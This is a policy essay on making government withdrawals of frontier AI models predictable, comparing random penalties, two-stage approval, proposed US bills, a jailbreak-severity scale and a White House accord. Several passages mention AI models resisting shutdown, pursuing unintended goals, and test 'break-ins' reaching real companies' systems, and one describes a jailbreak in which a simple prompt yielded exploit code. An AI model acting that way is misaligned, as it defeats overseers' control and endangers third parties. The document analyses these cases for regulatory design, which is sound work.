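Random penalties can be useful, since the first and third policies give labs the same average incentive. But the third works only if labs know the odds and trust officials to stick to them. Otherwise, labs have reason to delay a release until they see how officials treat a rival. Under the first policy, they would learn nothing by waiting. It is also easier to check that officials chose models for inspection by lottery than that they had good reasons for each penalty.

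Officials with few staff may make more labs careful by concentrating inspections on randomly chosen models than by spreading them evenly. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best by cracking down at random. Suppose officials can inspect 10% of models, and labs are careful only if they face at least a 30% chance of inspection. A 10% chance for every model would not make any lab careful. If officials pick a third of models at random, tell the labs that made them, and inspect only from that group, each of those models has a 30% chance of inspection and those labs will be careful. The crackdown changes the chance of inspection but not the penalties.

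The June intervention mostly resembled a case in which inspection is predictable but penalties are random. Anthropic knew that the government and others would test Fable 5's safeguards, and it expected someone to find a jailbreak eventually, though chance partly determined when Amazon's researchers found theirs. But the company couldn't have looked up the penalty for such a flaw, because no schedule of penalties existed. Officials may have had a consistent reason for such a severe response, such as the power of the underlying model, but because that reason was unpublished, the penalty would still have looked much like a random one to the lab.

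## How could a government keep the power to withdraw models and still be predictable?

A government could keep its power to withdraw dangerous models and still tell labs in advance who will decide, on what evidence, and how long a withdrawal can last. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to do this since June 2026. Most would make the procedure much more predictable, but they leave much doubt about how serious a flaw has to be for a model to be withdrawn.

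### Deciding in two stages

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a regulator should decide in two stages. First, the regulator either approves a new AI system for general release or requires a limited trial and sets the number of users. After the trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer can release the system to everyone or must withdraw it.

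They compare this with two kinds of tax. A developer could pay for the harm its system actually causes, which works much like liability, or pay in advance for the harm the regulator expects. Both taxes go wrong when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't observe the developers' beliefs.

Suppose a system would earn its developer 100 but cause harm of 400 if it were dangerous. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 40%, and the developer puts it at 10%. A trial would cost 40 and reveal whether the system is dangerous. By the regulator's estimate, immediate release is worth 100 − 0.4 × 400 = −60 and a trial is worth 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20, so the developer should run the trial. But if the developer has to pay only for actual harm, it expects to pay 0.1 × 400 = 40. It therefore values immediate release at 100 − 40 = 60 and a trial at 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50, so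 it skips the trial.

An advance charge of 160 would prevent the immediate release, but it could lead to too many trials. The developer thinks a trial has a 90% chance of going well, so it would pay up to 90 for one, although the regulator values a trial at only 60. If a trial cost 75, the developer would run it even though it should drop the system. Under the two-stage policy, the regulator makes both decisions, so the developer's optimism doesn't affect them.

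The regulator also has to choose the size of the trial. A larger trial is more likely to reveal a problem but exposes more people to it. In the model, the chance that a trial produces an answer is (*n*/*κ*)^*α*, where *n* is the number of users, *κ* is the number that would guarantee an answer, and *α* describes how quickly information builds up. If *κ* is a million and *α* is 0.5, a trial with 250,000 users has a 50% chance of producing an answer.

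Financial regulators already do something similar. Since 2015, Britain's has let firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators now have such schemes.

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 also looked much like a trial stage, except that nobody had published the criteria for passing it. Having two stages makes the timing of a decision predictable, but labs also need to know those criteria. In the two-stage model, a withdrawal fully stops further harm, which is plausible for hosted AI models but not for published weights. The two-stage model also ends with the second decision, so it doesn't cover a jailbreak that someone discovers after full release, as happened with Fable 5.

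### Emergency powers

Several American proposals would give the government a clearer power to act after release. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) there. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new security agency. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models.

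| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal court once there is a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security Secretary | None | Reconsideration within five days, then a federal appeals court |
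| Rasser | A credible and acute threat | A new independent agency | A 72-hour review, a temporary order, and a written decision within 30 days | Court review |
| Center for American Progress | Not specified | The president | Temporary, with no stated length | Court review, and perhaps an override by Congress |

None of these is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act "this year", according to the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026). Neither bill appears to have passed, and both will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January.

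#### The FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would normally have to warn a lab and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order. In an emergency, the Secretary could skip the warning but would have to explain why in writing. The lab could apply for a hearing within ten days, see the information behind the order, and get a decision within 30 days of applying. Every order would have to state what would end it.

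If this had been the law in June, Anthropic would have known how to get Fable 5 back, but it might still have lost the model for just as long. One 45-day provisional order would have covered the whole 19-day outage, and courts could have heard only constitutional challenges to it until the Secretary issued a final order.

A final order would have been harder to justify, since the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were apparently minor and already known. But Anthropic's main defence, that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, might not have helped much, because the bill excludes publicly accessible information only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

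The bill would also prevent officials from using other laws to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might rule out another letter like the one Lutnick sent in June, but officials could try giving a different reason. His letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as an imminent catastrophic risk.

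A more serious weakness is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The Secretary could not use the new emergency power on those models, and labs would have no protection from the government's older powers over them. Officials could raise the threshold on their own, but lowering it would require a new law.

The largest labs would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. This requirement would depend partly on how much a company spends on AI development, much as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

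#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act targets models that act on their own. The June flaw probably would not have qualified, because it involved people getting past a model's safeguards. But the bill does not change other powers, so Commerce could still have sent its letter.

Labs might struggle to tell which incidents qualify. The definition includes a model pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, which could cover a lot of minor misbehaviour. It excludes incidents during structured testing in a controlled environment. The break-ins that labs disclosed over the summer began in tests but reached real companies' systems, so a lawyer could argue for or against excluding them.

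This matters for disclosure because a lab would have to report a qualifying incident within 15 days, and the report could give the Secretary grounds for a shutdown order. But the order would have to be proportionate, and could be as mild as suspending particular users.

#### A ladder of responses

Rasser would have the new agency match its response to the danger:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the lab would patch the model and monitor it.
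- If misuse became moderately easier, the lab would limit access and keep more detailed logs.
- If people could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, the agency would restrict the model until the lab had fixed it.
- For an acute threat to national security, the agency would issue an emergency order.

A lab would then have less to fear from reporting a small flaw. But Fable 5 could have belonged on either the mildest step or the third, because Amazon's researchers found what seems to have been a narrow jailbreak of a model whose underlying abilities were highly dangerous. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about roughly this question in June.

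Rasser would also require a 30-day review before every release. He argues this is better for labs because it is "a known, priceable cost". The agency would build on CAISI, which had only about 30 staff. He says the agency could handle an emergency in 72 hours because it would only be checking a specific claim against tests it had already run.

#### Likely effects on labs

The table below lists the effects that the theory of disclosure, testing and deterrence would predict. There is no direct evidence yet for any of them.

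| Design | Disclosure | Testing | Location | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage approval | Rises, as the regulator sees the trial results | Rises, as the regulator can require a trial | Some labs may launch first where they need no approval | Rises if labs know the pass mark |
| FRONTIER Act | Rises for the largest labs, which can't easily hide dangers from verifiers | Unclear, as a test may supply evidence for an order | Labs gain little by keeping models in-house, as orders can cover internal use | Rises somewhat, though the trigger is still vague |
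| AI Kill Switch Act | May fall for borderline incidents | May rise, as incidents inside controlled tests don't count | Labs with little revenue from their models escape it | Shifts towards controlling models and away from preventing misuse |
| Rasser's agency | Rises if small flaws bring only small penalties | Rises, through the review before release | Foreign launches may get easier if allies accept the reviews | Rises, as better safeguards earn a milder response |

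Neither bill would let officials recall published weights from people who already have them. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, concludes that officials should evaluate open models before publication. Otherwise, a stronger power over hosted models would slightly increase the incentive to publish weights.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get a powerful model approved. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* called on the Commerce Department to publish its criteria, including how severe a bug must be to count as an emergency.

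The scale for scoring jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could be part of the answer. Its four criteria are capability gain (compared with existing tools, including weaker AI models), breadth (how many kinds of attack the jailbreak unlocks), ease of weaponisation (a jailbreak that works with a single prompt scores high) and discoverability (one that is already widely known online scores high).

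Anthropic's outline describes the most severe level, giving the example of a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic would begin deploying defences as soon as it confirmed such a case. The outline doesn't list the lower levels or explain how to combine the four scores.

A total score could determine the government's response. Suppose officials score each criterion from 0 to 3 and add up the results. If the total is below 5, they take no action. If it is from 5 to 8, they give the lab three days to make a repair, and if it is 9 or above, they suspend the model. The scores below are illustrative.

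| Criterion | Case for a low score in June | Case for a high score in June | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities | The bypass might have unlocked more from the best hacking model available | 0–2 |
| Breadth | It worked for one routine task | The same request might work on any codebase | 1–2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker would still have had to build an attack | The prompt was simple, and one answer included exploit code | 1–3 |
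| Discoverability | The technique wasn't public | A programmer could have found it by accident | 2–3 |

The total could be anywhere from 4 to 10, so two reasonable people could use the same scale and disagree about whether to leave Fable 5 alone or suspend it.

Adding the scores can also rank a harmless jailbreak above a very dangerous one. The harmless one could score 0 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 if it is broad, easy and well known, while the dangerous one could score 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 5 if it is narrow, difficult and secret. Officials could avoid some of these misrankings by requiring a minimum capability gain before they count the other scores.

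Most of the argument about June would then have been over capability gain. Independent testers could have spent a few days trying to get Fable 5 to produce something that weaker models couldn't. If they had failed, officials would have had good reason to treat the flaw as minor. A jailbreak that gives attackers something new in June may also no longer do so by December.

Maldonado wants Congress to set up a standard system for rating flaws in AI models, based on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Labs could use the ratings to predict how officials would react to a flaw, which would make labs more willing to look for flaws. But a lab shouldn't have the final say on its own score, because it has an interest in a low one.

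### Safe harbours, notice, expiry and compensation

A safe harbour would protect labs that report flaws and repair them within a set time. It could still allow the government to suspend a model. As with fines for self-reported violations, a lab will report a flaw if the government can credibly promise that the lab will lose less from any suspension than it expects to lose by hiding the flaw. Allowing suspensions addresses the main objection to a safe harbour, which is that some flaws are too dangerous to leave in place during the repair, so officials would be tempted to break a promise never to suspend the model.

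The existing proposals don't go this far. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a lab that corrects a trivial violation within 30 days hasn't broken the law, but the exemption wouldn't stop a shutdown order. Maldonado's safe harbours are for legitimate research by universities, small businesses and developers of small models, and don't cover frontier labs.

Maldonado, however, would have officials tell the lab about a jailbreak confidentially, set a deadline for repairing it, and take stronger action only if the repair failed. Such notice also gives attackers more time to use the jailbreak. If a shutdown would cost the lab and its customers 5 units a day and the repair takes 14 days, notice saves 70 units, so it is worth giving only if the expected harm in those two weeks is below 70. Officials could give less notice for more severe flaws. Even when they have to act immediately, they can explain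 what is wrong, which by Anthropic's account they did not do in June.

Automatic expiry limits how much a lab can lose before officials have to justify the recall again. Suppose a model earns 10 a week, and an open-ended recall is equally likely to last 3 weeks or 30. The lab loses either 30 or 300, so the average loss is 165, with a standard deviation of 135. If the order must end after 45 days, the larger loss falls to about 64, the average to about 47 and the standard deviation to about 17.

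A danger may outlast the order, though, so any sensible law has to allow renewal, which makes the time limit much weaker. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order and one final order could together keep a model offline for 135 days, and by then the lab might have replaced it.

Requiring the government to compensate labs for withdrawn models would give officials a reason to check their evidence before acting. But if the government covered the full cost of every withdrawal, labs would have less reason to be careful, because avoiding a withdrawal would no longer save them money. The government could instead pay only when a later review finds that the model had no serious flaw, though officials might then hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model for fear of making an expensive mistake.

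Neither bill would compensate labs or their customers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June order and told the court that losing the models was making its business less viable, according to Rasser. Compensating customers wouldn't make labs less careful, but it would give customers less reason to arrange a backup.

### The White House accord

The administration has so far preferred a voluntary agreement to new laws. On September 29, Trump signed one with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk for SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, work with an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee evaluate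 the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

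| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no set date to finish. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor models "around critical areas" to keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This suggests that the summer's break-ins worried officials more than jailbreaks did.

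The accord does little to make recalls more predictable, because none of its steps limits when or how officials can withdraw a model. It might help indirectly if officials are more lenient with labs that comply. Suppose a lab faces a 30% chance of a recall costing 100. It thinks there is an even chance that complying would reduce this to 10%, and an even chance that it would make no difference. Its overall chance of a recall is 20%, so the expected loss falls from 30 to 20, but the standard deviation falls only from about 46 to 40. If officials had firmly committed to leniency, the expected loss would be 10 and the standard deviation 30.

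The accord could also give officials a new reason to intervene. Commerce can already reimpose controls on Anthropic if the company breaks its June commitments, and officials might treat a missed deadline under the accord similarly. Labs can't tell in advance whether officials would do so.

The audits could still improve safety. A lab may be more candid with an auditor who reports to its own board than with one who must alert the Commerce Secretary. But officials and the public may then learn little from the results, and each lab can choose an undemanding auditor.

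Officials could reduce the uncertainty further by making a promise of their own, such as to give written reasons for any recall and state what would end it. Labs couldn't enforce that promise either, but they would know if officials broke it.
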